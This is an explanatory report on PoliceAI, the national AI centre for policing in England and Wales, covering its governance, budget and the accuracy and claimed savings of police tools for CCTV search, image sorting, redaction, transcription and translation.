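# PoliceAI: the national centre for artificial intelligence in policing in England and Wales

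## What PoliceAI is, who runs it and what it can do

PoliceAI is the national centre for artificial intelligence in policing in England and Wales. Its staff of about 50 test AI tools, help police forces adopt them and coordinate the police response to criminals who use AI. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, funds the centre. The College of Policing, the professional body that sets police standards and training, hosts it. The government launched PoliceAI on 10 June 2026 and expects the tools it spreads to free up working time equal to that of 3,000 officers.

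A common description, as in IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026), is of a UK hub that speeds up crime investigations. That is wrong about the territory and misleading about the work. The centre covers England and Wales only; Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own police services, which are outside the scheme. It also investigates no crimes. Police forces run the tools, and their officers decide what to do with the results. (The word "hub" is not purely a journalist's invention, since the College used it too when it advertised for a director.)

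### Why 43 forces wanted, or needed, one team

England and Wales has 43 territorial police forces, each under a chief officer who decides independently how to run operations and which software to use. According to the government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), chief officers have so far paid for most police AI out of their own core budgets. They answer for it to their Police and Crime Commissioners, the locally elected officials who oversee forces. Parliament sets legal limits through laws including the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018. Within those limits, ministers can fund a force's tools but don't choose them. In the two financial years before the centre opened, the Home Office put more than £50m into police AI, including vans for live facial recognition (cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people) and subsidies for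 redaction software.

Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, argued against this arrangement in general terms when she gave evidence to MPs in September 2026. She said that forces of very different sizes have to be good at both tackling neighbourhood crime and specialist regional or national work, and that few can do both to the same standard (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

For AI the case is narrower, and probably stronger. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the policing minister Sarah Jones pointed out that most AI products rest on the same small set of underlying models, so it would be pointless for each force to check them separately for accuracy and bias. Without a national check, a handful of the 43 forces might do good checks of their own while many others took the supplier's word. The government concedes in the factsheet that some forces lack the means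 to do this work at all. It also says that companies and academics with something to offer the police often cannot tell whom to approach.

Twenty-nine Police and Crime Commissioners and two deputy mayors dispute the argument that the 43 forces duplicate each other's work. In a letter quoted in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* (Shaw, 2026), they call it "incorrect" and point to established regional and national collaborations. They were opposing force mergers, not PoliceAI, but their point is relevant to PoliceAI because policing already had several national bodies. These included a Police Digital Service for information security, a company called BlueLight Commercial for joint purchasing, a National Data and Analytics Office, and a Police Chief Scientific Adviser with a budget for trials. According to the government, policing still lacked a team dedicated to evaluating AI models for all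 forces.

A single national test of a model reduces how much each force has to check for itself, but each force still has to do some checking. Two forces can run the same model on records of different quality, with differently trained staff and different instructions, and get different error rates.

### How the centre came about

PoliceAI grew out of the AI team of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body through which chief officers coordinate. Alex Murray, a former temporary chief constable and former director at the National Crime Agency, led that work. With Home Office funding, he published a national AI strategy and guidance for forces, including an "AI Adoption Playbook".

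The Home Office announced the national centre in January 2026 in its White Paper on police reform, *From local to national: a new model for policing*. White Papers set out government policy, often ahead of legislation. Work to set up the centre began in April. The consultancy Deloitte helped the NPCC team design the operating model, though the Home Office stressed that it was not itself partnering with any company to deliver the centre. Jones formally launched PoliceAI on 10 June, with Murray as interim director.

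PoliceAI was still being set up when it launched. In the factsheet, published one day earlier, the Home Office said it was still recruiting staff, agreeing priorities, finalising funding and working out how to monitor and evaluate the centre. The figure of around 50 employees comes from the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), issued on launch day.

### What the centre does

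The government has given PoliceAI three functions. One is an AI Lab, which tests commercial products and open-source models (models that anyone may download and run) on British police work. The Lab's staff can also adapt a model by adjusting it on relevant data, building a simpler interface for it, or writing a guide to the instructions that get the best results. They will run a "sandbox", a closed environment in which police can try a model on data before using it in a live case. They also keep up with the technology, with help from bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government.

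Another team supports adoption by helping forces with the initial costs of a new tool, negotiating national purchases with BlueLight Commercial, publishing guidance and helping forces adapt their working practices. Jones said the centre can directly subsidise software licences, training, evaluation and the cost of reorganising work. These subsidies may become its main source of influence. PoliceAI cannot order a chief constable to use a tool, but one with a tight budget will seriously consider a tool that has already been tested and partly paid for.

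The remaining function is called "strategy, oversight and coordination". Its staff choose which uses of AI to pursue, publish a public register of the tools that forces use, and keep in touch with similar teams elsewhere in government, such as the Defence AI Centre, so that the police can reuse what others have built. The centre also contains a Policing AI Threat Hub, which works on criminal uses of AI such as deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). Most of this work is oversight only in a loose sense, and nothing in the published description gives the centre the power to forbid a tool.

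For the first year the government set these priorities:

- assistants that help officers prepare case files, the bundles of evidence and forms that go to prosecutors
- assistants for disclosure, the duty to identify unused material and give the defence whatever might help it
- tools that check whether forces have recorded crimes correctly
- rapid analysis of CCTV and other digital media, and the sorting of images
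- pilots of transcription and translation
- a full exploration of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with rules for its use
- ways of tackling retail crime and tool theft, for instance by matching stolen goods to online listings.

The largest commitment is a set of pilots in up to ten forces, in which officers use AI to sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence. In the launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government scheduled the pilots for the financial year 2026–27 and promised to extend the tools to all forces in 2027. That leaves very little time between the end of the pilots and the national rollout, so the timetable would have to change if a pilot gave mixed results.

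### What it leaves to others

PoliceAI will not host AI models for everyday police work. Forces will do that themselves or use a national service such as the Police Digital Service. PoliceAI will build a model from scratch only if policing has a distinct need that no available model can meet and there is a strong value-for-money case. It will not assess cyber security, which is already the Police Digital Service's job. Chief officers, not PoliceAI, will continue to judge whether using a given tool is ethical and take operational decisions on what it produces.

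If a force wanted software that summarises case files, the AI Lab might test the underlying model and report its error rate. The adoption team might pay part of the licence fee, and the Police Digital Service would check the software's security. The chief constable would then decide whether to use the software, for which cases, and with what checks by officers. If a summary left out an important fact, the chief constable would be accountable, even if the Lab had tested the model and the Home Office had paid for the software.

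The government states in the factsheet that it will not ask PoliceAI to focus on commercialising its products, because its sole focus must be public safety. Yet when the College advertised for a permanent director, it asked for familiarity with licensing and for someone who could find opportunities for "IP-based value creation for policing". The two are compatible if selling is a sideline, but they suggest that the people setting up the centre had not entirely decided what commercial role it should have.

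### Four terms for judging the tools

The police use "AI" loosely. In official papers it covers number-plate recognition and face matching as well as chatbots. These technologies fail in quite different ways, and four terms help to distinguish the failures.

A *language model* is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to an instruction. An officer might give one the transcript of a two-hour interview and ask for a one-page summary.

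A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. At the launch, Jones gave an example from the West Midlands, where an AI model invented a football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv and the false information entered the police force's decision-making. She said that AI "will never have a zero-error rate".

For a search tool, *recall* is the share of relevant items that it finds, and *precision* is the share of the items it flags that are relevant. Suppose a suspect's van appears in 100 CCTV clips, and the software flags 120 clips, of which 90 show the van.

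- Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The software missed ten clips.
- Precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Officers will watch 30 clips for nothing.

Precision and recall usually trade off. If the force sets the software to flag anything faintly resembling the van, it will miss fewer clips but waste more of the officers' time. Officers notice poor precision the same afternoon because they have to watch the useless clips, but they may never notice poor recall, because the tool is meant to save anyone from watching the rest of the footage. A claim that software got through hundreds of hours of video in an afternoon therefore gives only its speed, and one would also want to know its recall.

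### Who answers to whom

PoliceAI exists because the Home Office gives the College of Policing a grant under section 57 of the Police Act 1996, which lets the Home Secretary fund organisations and services that she thinks will make the police more efficient and effective. PoliceAI has no Act of Parliament of its own. The grant agreement sets the centre's objectives each year, in line with the Home Secretary's priorities.

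On paper, the director answers to the College of Policing's chief executive and board, who answer to the Home Secretary. *Director of Police AI*, the College's job advertisement of July 2026, instead makes the director directly accountable to the chief executive "and to Home Office Ministers". *Director Police AI*, the College's companion page for candidates, names only the chief executive. The difference may not matter much in practice. The Home Office writes the objectives and supplies the money, and the College's recruitment timetable put a Home Office director on the two-person interview panel, so any director would treat ministers as people they answer to.

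The government could create PoliceAI at once because the arrangement needed no new legislation, and it has openly said that speed was part of the appeal. But a future Home Secretary could also redirect the centre by rewriting the grant agreement, or close it by not renewing the grant, without a vote in Parliament.

Chief officers answer separately to their Police and Crime Commissioners, until the government abolishes and replaces those posts. The people who test a tool and the people who use it therefore answer to different people. The two lines of accountability meet only at the Home Secretary, who has no direct say in how a force uses its software.

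### The money

Reports of the launch mix up several sums, partly because the government announced them together.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £75m over three years | PoliceAI |
| £115m over three years | Police AI and automation as a whole under the White Paper, with PoliceAI as one item |
| £26m | A national facial recognition system |
| £141m | The £115m and the £26m together; "£140 million" in the launch announcement |

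The £75m appears to be part of the £115m. If so, about £40m is left for the other items on the White Paper's list: redaction software, "robotic process automation" (software that follows fixed rules to do routine clerical tasks), help with calls to 101 (the police non-emergency number), and 40 more live facial recognition units. The split may change, since Jones described the £75m as a minimum.

At the launch, the government announced £16.5m for improving contact between police and public. It presented this as a further investment, but the £115m already includes work on 101 calls, so adding the two figures may count some money twice. There were also smaller sums, including £9.3m for a programme against organised exploitation that gives forces translation and transcription tools, and £3.4m over four years for academic work on responsible AI.

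£75m is a small budget for a national service. Spread evenly over three years, it comes to £25m a year, or roughly £580,000 for each of the 43 forces, and the centre has to pay its own staff out of that before it subsidises any licences. The money is enough to test models properly and pay for pilots, but not to buy and run several new tools in every force for long, so most of the lasting cost will probably fall on chief officers' own budgets.

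### The position in December 2026

Keir Starmer's government, which created PoliceAI, ended less than six weeks after the launch. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. He kept Mahmood as Home Secretary, and Jones remained a Minister of State at the Home Office (Quinn, 2026, *Burnham announces slate of new ministers*). Quinn's list gives ministers' ranks and departments but not their briefs, and Anna Turley joined the Home Office at the same rank, so it is not clear from the list whether Jones is still responsible for policing.

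The policy survived the change. On 11 August the College set out the centre's work in *National innovation landscape* (2026) much as it had in June: strategy, support for forces, a public register and an AI lab. In September Mahmood told the Home Affairs Committee that the case for police reform was unchanged. Burnham's arrival did unsettle the plan to merge the 43 forces into fewer. He wants to devolve power to mayors, and Mahmood had asked Lord Hogan-Howe, the former Metropolitan Police Commissioner who was reviewing the map of forces, to retest his evidence with that in mind. By mid-November Hogan-Howe had delivered his findings, but the Home Office had not published them. Shaw reported that they were believed to recommend fewer than a dozen forces, and described the Prime Minister as lukewarm.

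Mergers would change PoliceAI's task considerably, because a dozen chief officers are easier to persuade than 43 and a dozen record systems are easier to connect to a new tool. For now, the centre has to plan for the existing forces. When Mahmood spoke to police leaders on 18 November, she began with about 200 new "Local Police Commands" at town and council level. *Future of Wales's four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that she left open what would happen to the boundaries of the four Welsh forces.

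The centre's leadership is also unsettled. In July the College advertised the permanent director's job at £174,000 a year for three years, with a possible bonus of up to 10%. Applications closed on 23 August, and the panel was due to interview on 22 and 29 September. The College had apparently not announced an appointment by early December. It may have chosen someone and not yet named them, but Murray is the only director anyone has publicly confirmed. The director's boss, College chief executive Sir Andy Marsh, is changing jobs too. Marsh, the other member of the interview panel, is the newly appointed Chief Inspector of Constabulary, according to Shaw. He took PoliceAI into the College and will now lead the inspectorate that examines the forces using its tools.

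The government intends to move PoliceAI from the College into the National Police Service, a planned body that would take over counter-terrorism policing and other national work and provide common systems for local forces. Unlike PoliceAI, the service needs an Act of Parliament, because the powers of its commissioner and the balance between the commissioner and the Home Secretary have to be set out in law. Mahmood told MPs in September that drafting of the police reform Bill was well under way and that a joint authority of Home Office and police staff was working out what the service would need on its first day. She gave no launch date and said firmer timing would have to wait until the Bill reached Parliament. Two months later, the Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) still described the service as the top layer of a future system.

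Until the Bill passes, PoliceAI stays where it is and is funded by a grant. If its three years of funding count from April 2026, the grant ends in March 2029. Shaw says most pundits expect a general election in 2028, so a different government may well decide whether to renew the grant and whether there is a National Police Service for the centre to join.

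## Searching and redacting video and images

CCTV analysis and image sorting are among PoliceAI's first-year priorities, and the Home Office pays for video redaction through a parallel programme. These tools are meant to save officers from going through every frame themselves. How much time they save depends partly on routine work that ministers rarely mention, such as collecting the footage and checking the results.

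### How a CCTV search works

London has an estimated one million CCTV cameras, but officers often still have to collect recordings in person, sometimes on a CD, according to *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology* by Sir Mark Rowley, who runs the Metropolitan Police, the capital's main force. The College of Policing's *CCTV* guidance requires anyone who retrieves footage from a CCTV system to complete basic training first.

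Staff then have to get the recording to play before search software can process it. An undated article in the trade magazine Police Professional cited a report that this task took up 40% of the working day in police CCTV imaging departments, though the figure may be out of date. The article also cited a study by Mark Sugrue of Kinesense, a video software company, who counted more than 3,000 video file formats, most of which need their maker's own player.

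Cumbria Constabulary, in *CCTV analytical capability is helping police catch criminals and safeguard the vulnerable*, gives an unusually clear account of what happens next. The force uses BriefCam, a commercial product. The software picks out each person or vehicle that crosses the screen and stores a short description. For a person, this covers:

- apparent sex, and whether the person is an adult or a child
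- the colour of upper and lower clothing, and whether it is long or short
- any hat, face covering or backpack, and anything carried in the hand
- estimated height, speed and path across the screen.

The software stores a vehicle's colour and type. Cumbria says the software doesn't record people's hair colour, skin colour or gait. A search therefore finds people who fit a description but, unlike live facial recognition, doesn't identify them by name.

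An officer then sets filters. They might ask for adults in a blue long-sleeved top with a backpack, on four cameras, between nine and midnight. The software hides everything else, and the officer looks through the remaining clips and decides whether any shows the right person.

Cumbria gives the example of a burglary in Barrow in April 2024, when a thief took a bank card and a black fleece with a rip near the armpit. Staff ran 36 hours of footage from 12 cameras through BriefCam and within minutes had found the suspect in numerous places by his clothing. CCTV also showed the offender in a black fleece at a newsagent's where he used the stolen card. Officers recovered the ripped fleece when they arrested the man, and he pleaded guilty. The software was useful because it narrowed the footage down quickly. But black fleeces are common, and the strongest evidence came from the card and the rip,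 neither of which BriefCam records.

### Where it breaks

Poor footage causes problems at every stage. A person at the far end of a car park may be only a few dozen pixels tall, too small for the software to detect. Many cameras switch to infrared at night and record in black and white, so searching by colour does not work. If a camera's clock is an hour slow, a search by time will return the wrong footage unless somebody has noted the error.

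Each added filter also gives the software another chance to miss the suspect. If it identifies the sex, the top and the backpack correctly 90% of the time each, and the errors are independent, a search on all three will find only about 73% of the suspect's appearances (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even if the software makes no mistakes, a search that includes the suspect's jacket won't find him after he takes it off.

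Using fewer filters would help, but officers would then have more to look at. Cumbria's CCTV manager described a search of 250 hours of footage that produced more than 450,000 searchable objects. A filter that let through 1% of them would leave an officer with more than 4,500 to check.

An officer who checks the clips will usually spot a false match, but a missed sighting is likely to go unnoticed. A missed sighting may harm a suspect as well as help one. For example, an officer who searches for a man in a black fleece may never see the clip of somebody else climbing out of a window. Cumbria's account includes no figures for recall or precision.

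### The 800-hour kidnapping case

The government's preferred example of AI search is a kidnapping case. At the centre's launch, Jones said that searching 800 hours of footage "took three hours" and led to an early guilty plea, and the Home Office repeated the claim in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Neither the minister nor the department identified the force, the tool or the date, and nobody seems to have published an original account.

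The closest match is *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police* (Arroyo, 2024), a post on the blog of BriefCam, a company with a product to sell. It describes a kidnapping with 1,200 hours of relevant video, in which Cumbria's officers searched the footage and identified the suspect in under an hour. Both numbers differ from the government's, so this may well be a different case.

It is also unclear whether the three hours were the time the software took to process the files, the time an officer spent searching afterwards, or both. Watching 800 hours of video in three hours would mean playing it at about 267 times normal speed, so no officer watched most of this footage. Cumbria's search of 250 hours of video took less than two hours, apparently including processing, so three hours could cover both processing and searching on faster machines. The figure probably excludes the time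 needed to collect and convert the recordings.

The comparison with 800 hours is also misleading because officers without the software would not have spent 800 hours watching the footage. Cumbria estimated that its 250 hours of footage would have taken at least four days of work by the old method. If a day is one 7.5-hour shift, that is 30 hours, so staff reviewed about eight hours of footage per hour worked, presumably by fast-forwarding and skipping. At that rate, 800 hours of footage would have taken one officer about 13 shifts.

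Larger-scale figures from London suggest similar savings. In its announcement *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI*, the Metropolitan Police said that video analysis had saved 454 officer days across 23 major investigations, including homicides, which together involved more than 16,000 hours of CCTV. That averages about 700 hours of footage and 20 officer days saved per investigation. At that rate, analysing 800 hours would save about 23 days. The Met did not explain how it estimated the time manual review would have taken, or report how many sightings the analysis missed.

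If the kidnapping case was typical, the software probably saved between two and a half and four and a half working weeks of one officer's time. That is a big saving, especially when a victim is still missing. Other tools may save less time. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reported in January 2026 that two forces were testing an AI system that speeds up video search by 60%. If that means 60% less time, a ten-hour search would take four hours.

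The government has published nothing about what the software missed in the kidnapping footage. The guilty plea is weak evidence that the search was complete, because a defendant who pleads guilty gives up the trial at which the defence might have tested the footage, and other evidence may have persuaded him to plead.

### The College's evaluation of object recognition

A more careful study was under way before the launch. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* describes a project with the consultancy Crest Advisory that began in January 2026 and was due to finish in April. The College lists it under the West Midlands region, but it covers three unnamed forces, each of which delivers the software to investigators in a different way.

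The researchers, Chris Price and Rebecca Bruce-Smith, planned four pieces of work. They would agree with the forces which outcomes the software should improve and how to measure them. They would study how each force had introduced the software and what obstacles it had met. They would do case studies of real investigations to show how officers used the results. Finally, they would compare the three approaches in a cost-benefit analysis, including the cost of "ingestion time", the time the software takes to process footage before anyone can search it.

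This is a good design for testing whether the tools are worth what forces pay for them, and it would settle the question of machine time and officer time that the kidnapping example leaves open. The published plan does not mention any test of how many relevant clips the software misses. To measure that, the researchers would need some footage that people had watched in full, so that they could compare the software's findings with a complete list. Such a list is expensive to produce, but a sample of a few dozen hours could be used to test many tools.

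The College's project page had no results in early June 2026, more than a month after the due date. Jones promised that PoliceAI's own pilots with digital evidence, planned for the 2026–27 financial year, would include technical assessments of how well the AI performs.

It isn't clear how many forces search video this way. The trade body techUK complained of a lack of national figures on police use of AI in *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025), and had to rely on published case studies, reports and procurement data.

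### Sorting images of child sexual abuse

A seized laptop can hold hundreds of thousands of pictures. Investigators have to find any that show child sexual abuse and grade them from category A (the most serious) to C, because courts in England and Wales sentence offenders partly by the severity of the images. At the launch, the NPCC listed a tool to identify and categorise these images among PoliceAI's projects already under way. It said the tool was meant to reduce officers' exposure to harmful material and speed up investigations. The case for reducing exposure is strong. The Home Office's White Paper *From local to national* (2026) attributes post-traumatic stress and similar injuries among police staff largely to repeated exposure to trauma and the pressures of front-line work.

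Software can fairly easily identify pictures that police have seen before. It calculates a digital fingerprint for each file and checks it against a database of known abuse images that people have already graded. A new picture has no fingerprint on record, so a classifier, a model trained on graded examples, has to estimate from the content whether the picture shows abuse and how severe it is.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a laptop holds 100,000 new pictures, 500 of which show abuse. Suppose also that the classifier finds 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

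| | Show abuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 490 | 995 | 1,485 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,505 | 98,515 |

An investigator now has 1,485 pictures to look at, which saves a lot of time. But if they check all of them, they still see 490 of the 500 abuse images, so the classifier has barely reduced their exposure to the harmful material. Exposure falls a lot only if the force accepts some of the software's grades without human review, has staff check only a sample, or shows them the pictures blurred or at a smaller size. These measures can make the software's mistakes harder to catch.

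Some mistakes do much more harm than others. A missed image may be the only picture of an unidentified child who still lives with the abuser. Checking a sample of the unflagged pictures would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because a random thousand from the example above would contain, on average, 0.1 of the ten missed images. A false flag on a family's holiday photograph wastes a few seconds if an investigator looks at it, but if no one does, it could help to justify an arrest or keep a parent away from their children. Grading a picture in the wrong category can also lead to the wrong charge or sentence.

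Because missing an image is so serious, a force would normally set the classifier to flag too many. The NPCC did not publish error rates for the tool or say how many flagged images a person would check.

### Redacting video and sound

Police redact footage before sharing it with courts and others to protect people's identities and details such as number plates. Footage from body-worn cameras is especially laborious to redact, because an officer who enters a house records everyone's faces, the letters on the table and whatever people say.

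Automatic redaction software first detects faces, number plates and screens in each frame, and may also search a transcript of the sound for names and addresses. Detection alone can miss some frames. An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames. If a bystander were in view throughout, software that found her face in 99.9% of them would leave it visible in 90, and anyone could pause the video on one of those.

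Tracking fills most of these gaps by linking the detections of one face from frame to frame. If the software finds the face in frames 100 and 102, it can work out where it was in frame 101. It then covers the face with a blur or solid block that moves with the person, and mutes or bleeps the chosen words. The usual problem is that the mask can jump from one person to another when they cross paths, exposing the witness and hiding the suspect.

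An officer has to decide whom to mask, because the software cannot identify which of five people in a kitchen is the suspect. Someone also has to check the result, since a missed face can put a witness in danger and a blur over a hand may hide a knife. If the checker watches the whole recording at normal speed, an hour of footage takes at least an hour to check.

### The figure of 550 officers

The official estimates come from the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that works with industry on technical problems. In an earlier case study, *Helping police redact sensitive information in media files*, ACE found that police made very limited use of automatic redaction. It then carried out the review described in *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing*, published in October 2025. Its staff interviewed teams in 16 forces, watched how they redacted footage and timed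 the work. They also saw demonstrations of six commercial tools and assessed each for speed and accuracy.

ACE reported that redacting about an hour of video by hand took nine hours on average, and found that automated tools could save up to 60% of the time. A 60% saving would cut the nine hours to 3.6. ACE also reported a trade-off between speed and accuracy among the tools, but its public summary doesn't give the error rates, so it's unclear whether the fastest tool would be the best buy or would leave more work for the person checking.

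From this research the Home Office derived a national figure: efficient use of redaction software could release 11,000 officer days a month, the equivalent of 550 constables. It assumed that a full-time officer works 20 shifts of 7.5 hours a month. The sums are simple:

- 11,000 days × 7.5 hours = 82,500 hours a month
- 82,500 hours × 12 months = 990,000 hours a year
- 11,000 days ÷ 20 shifts = 550 full-time equivalents (FTE), meaning an amount of working time equal to that of 550 full-time staff.

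Jones rounded the 990,000 hours up to "over a million hours" in June. That would be about a sixth of the six million hours the government promises from police AI overall.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 60% comes from a benchmarking exercise in which ACE and the Home Office measured current practice in several forces, then redacted the same footage with better tools and an "optimised efficient operational process". Some of the saving therefore comes from reorganising the work, for instance by deciding what needs redacting in a given case. A force that only bought the software should expect a smaller saving. Lord Katz (2026), writing to a fellow peer for the government, was appropriately cautious in saying that the tools cut redaction time "sometimes by up to 60%".

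The national total also seems to assume that every force achieves the full saving. If the average were 30%, the total would halve to 495,000 hours, or 275 FTE. But the Home Office counted only cases in which police sent a file to the Crown Prosecution Service for a charging decision. It left out footage that officers redacted for cases they later dropped, so the potential saving could be somewhat larger than estimated.

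If each hour of footage takes nine hours to redact by hand and the tools save 5.4 of them, saving 990,000 hours would mean that forces redact about 183,000 hours of footage a year for charging decisions, or roughly 80 hours a week in an average force. The Home Office has not published the volume it used, but a force could compare that weekly figure with its own records before counting on its share of the 550.

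A similar but separate estimate covers documents. In the NPCC's *Investing in tech would free up 15 million hours of police time* (2025), police chiefs estimated that redacting text with software would save around one million hours a year, worth £16m.

Jones said the Home Office had supported 26 of the 43 forces with redaction tools by June 2026 and had opened another round of funding in May. That count doesn't show how many investigators in those forces use the software routinely, and other forces may have bought tools with their own money. The saving of 550 FTE in the department's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, is for adoption by all forces, and the government did not say in June how many hours the first 26 had saved.

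## Transcribing and translating interviews, messages and calls

Redaction software has to turn the sound in body-worn camera footage into text before it can mute a name. Police have many other uses for this technology. Officers type up interviews, search seized phones for messages in languages they can't read, and take notes on calls from the public. Software can now produce a first version of this work in minutes. A person then has to check it, and how carefully depends on how the police intend to use the text.

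### How software turns speech into text

Transcription software cuts a recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures the strength of different pitches in each. A neural network, a program trained on many hours of speech paired with correct transcripts, then converts these measurements into words, using both what the sound resembles and which words are likely to come next. Many systems also work out who is speaking.

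Knowing which words are likely helps the software cope with a cough or a mumble. But its mistakes then tend to be real words in plausible sentences, which a reader can easily miss. The government's published text of Jones's speech at PoliceAI's launch has mistakes of this kind. In it, translated data creates "new evidential needs", where she almost certainly said "leads", and the police want to know what "is being solved" in tool thefts, where the sense requires "stolen". It isn't clear whether a person or a machine transcribed the speech.

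The usual measure of accuracy is the *word error rate*. A tester compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the software replaced, left out or added. The rate is this count divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a witness says the 13 words in the first row below.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I did not see him take the phone from her bag last night (correct) | 0 | 0% |
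| I did see him take the phone from her bag last night | 1 | 8% |
| I did not see him take a phone from the bag last night | 2 | 15% |

The transcript with one error leaves out "not" and so turns a person who saw nothing into an eyewitness. The transcript with two errors has about twice the error rate but would mislead hardly anyone. In a full interview of 6,000 words, the missing "not" would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the error rate. To find out whether a transcript is safe to use as evidence, a tester therefore has to count the errors that change the meaning, especially in negatives, names, numbers and who said what.

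An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. If the software gets 4% of words wrong for nine-tenths of speakers and 14% wrong for the rest, its average is 5%. Accents that were rare in the training recordings, background noise and people talking over one another usually raise the error rate. A supplier's score on clear test recordings would be a poor guide to accuracy in an interview recorded in an echoing room. The Home Office appears to have published no word error rates for the police's transcription tools, overall or by accent, language or recording quality.

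### How software translates

Translation software works in a similar way. A neural network trained on texts in two languages represents each word of the original in its context, then writes the English one piece at a time. It works best on long, well-edited documents in widely used languages. Messages on a suspect's phone are short, misspelled and full of slang, and they often depend on things that only the sender and recipient know.

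Romanian provides examples of how machine translation can go wrong. *A luat banii* can mean "he took the money" or "she took the money", because the verb doesn't show the person's sex and Romanian speakers usually leave out the pronoun. English needs a pronoun, so the software has to pick one and may point to the wrong suspect. *Pește* means "fish" but is also slang for a pimp. A literal translation would turn a message about a pimp into one about food, and an English keyword search would miss it.

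Word error rate is a poor test of translation because a sentence can have several good translations that share few words. Testers instead have bilingual people judge the output, or score it automatically against human translations. They can infer little from a system's results in Romanian about how well it translates Kurdish or Vietnamese.

### The Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme

Most of the public evidence on police use of these tools comes from the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme (TOEX), which the NPCC leads. It began as a pilot in 2021 and has teams of analysts around the country who help forces with complex cases such as child sexual exploitation and trafficking. It also runs a secure online platform, the Capabilities Environment, where investigators can use its software:

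- TOEX Translate translates text in bulk, mainly from seized phones. It uses Microsoft's translation service and, according to SWROCU, the organised crime unit for south-west England, handles more than 130 languages.
- TOEX Transcribe turns audio and video into text. The programme designed it for formal police interviews.
- Another tool, DART, summarises the contents of a phone and searches them for keywords.
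- A Companies House tool looks for links between people and companies.

The platform was originally for the programme's own staff, but investigators in all 43 forces can now apply to use it for any suitable case. TOEX's *Technical Support* reported that 27 forces had joined by about September 2025, and that each tool had a data protection assessment and a test of its defences against hackers. These checks matter when the files contain victims' messages, but they don't test whether the translations are right.

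In May 2026, the Home Office announced £9.3m for the programme for 2026–27 in *Record funding to tackle grooming gangs and child sex abuse*. This was only £0.5m more than the £8.8m that Jones (2025) had given for the year before in *Exploitation*, though Jones called it a "cash injection". Another minister had announced an additional sum in August 2025, so the increase may be even smaller. The money pays for the whole programme, including its analysts, and the department gave no separate figure for translation and transcription.

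### What the savings figures count

In its White Paper of January 2026, the Home Office said that forces had made over £42m of "opportunity savings" with the programme's tools, and that transcription alone had saved an estimated 33,000 investigator hours. It did not explain how either figure was calculated, and it noted that only some of the tools used AI. The following week, Katz (2026), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, gave a fellow peer the same figures but described the tools as "AI-supported", without that qualification.

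The programme's publications indicate where the money figure comes from. One force was quoted £2,000 and two weeks for a human translation of 6,000 lines of "Iraqi text". TOEX translated it by machine in under five minutes for 83p. By January 2024, TOEX had translated more than 290 million characters for £2,410, or about £8.30 per million. At that rate, 83p buys roughly 100,000 characters, so the human translation would have cost about 2p a character.

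In mid-2025 the programme said it was approaching one billion translated characters and £16.5m of savings. That works out at 1.65p a character, close to what a human translator would have charged. The savings figure therefore looks very much like the number of characters multiplied by the human price, although other tools may account for some of it.

Open Innovation's independent evaluation for the Home Office's AI team, summarised in TOEX's *Latest E-Magazine Published*, supports this reading. The evaluators valued TOEX Translate at the market price of the translations it produced. They estimated the net benefit at between £8,200 and £231,600 per force, depending on how much each used the tool, and at more than £14m for the programme's own teams in the year to February 2025. But they also found that much of this material would not have been translated without the software.

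A force that gets a translation it would never have paid for gains information but saves no money. That information may be worth more than the £2,000 or nothing at all, depending on what the messages contain. "Opportunity savings" of £42m therefore do not mean that forces have £42m to spend on something else.

The 33,000 hours are a better measure of freed time, at least in principle. The government equates six million hours with 3,000 officers, or 2,000 hours each. At that rate, 33,000 hours is about 16.5 officer-years, spread over up to two years. The platform records every use of each tool, so the programme probably multiplied the length of the recordings by an assumed saving. If so, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on whether the programme subtracted the time spent checking. If an officer takes four hours to type up an hour of interview, and an hour and a half to correct a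 machine's version, the saving is two and a half hours, and counting all four would overstate it by 60%.

The evaluators found that TOEX Transcribe saved time and money when officers had previously typed up their own interviews. In forces that used it to replace typists, the work moved from lower-paid staff to higher-paid officers, and costs and workloads rose. TOEX blamed the way those forces had introduced the tool, which seems fair. But a national rollout would face the same problem, and a force that had cut its typists to save money could easily make this mistake.

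Scottish Legal News' *England* reported a larger estimate for the probation service. In a National Audit Office case study, a tool called Justice Transcribe, which records notes of meetings, could save 450,000 staff hours a year. The saving may not carry over to police interviews, because a probation officer who was in the room can correct the notes from memory, and few of those notes will be tested in cross-examination.

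### The Romanian data

At PoliceAI's launch, the government's main example of machine translation was a case involving downloaded data in Romanian. Jones said the equivalent of 500,000 e-books "was translated into English immediately" and that this led to the arrest of an organised crime gang. The published speech gives the offence as "catch point theft", apparently a mishearing of "cashpoint theft" (theft involving cash machines). In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the Home Office repeated the story without naming the offence or the language.

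Neither account identifies the force, the software or the date. The software could well be TOEX Translate, but no one has confirmed this. The programme's magazine describes a Romanian investigation by its team in north-east England. That case concerned sexual exploitation, and the account doesn't mention machine translation, so it is probably a different one.

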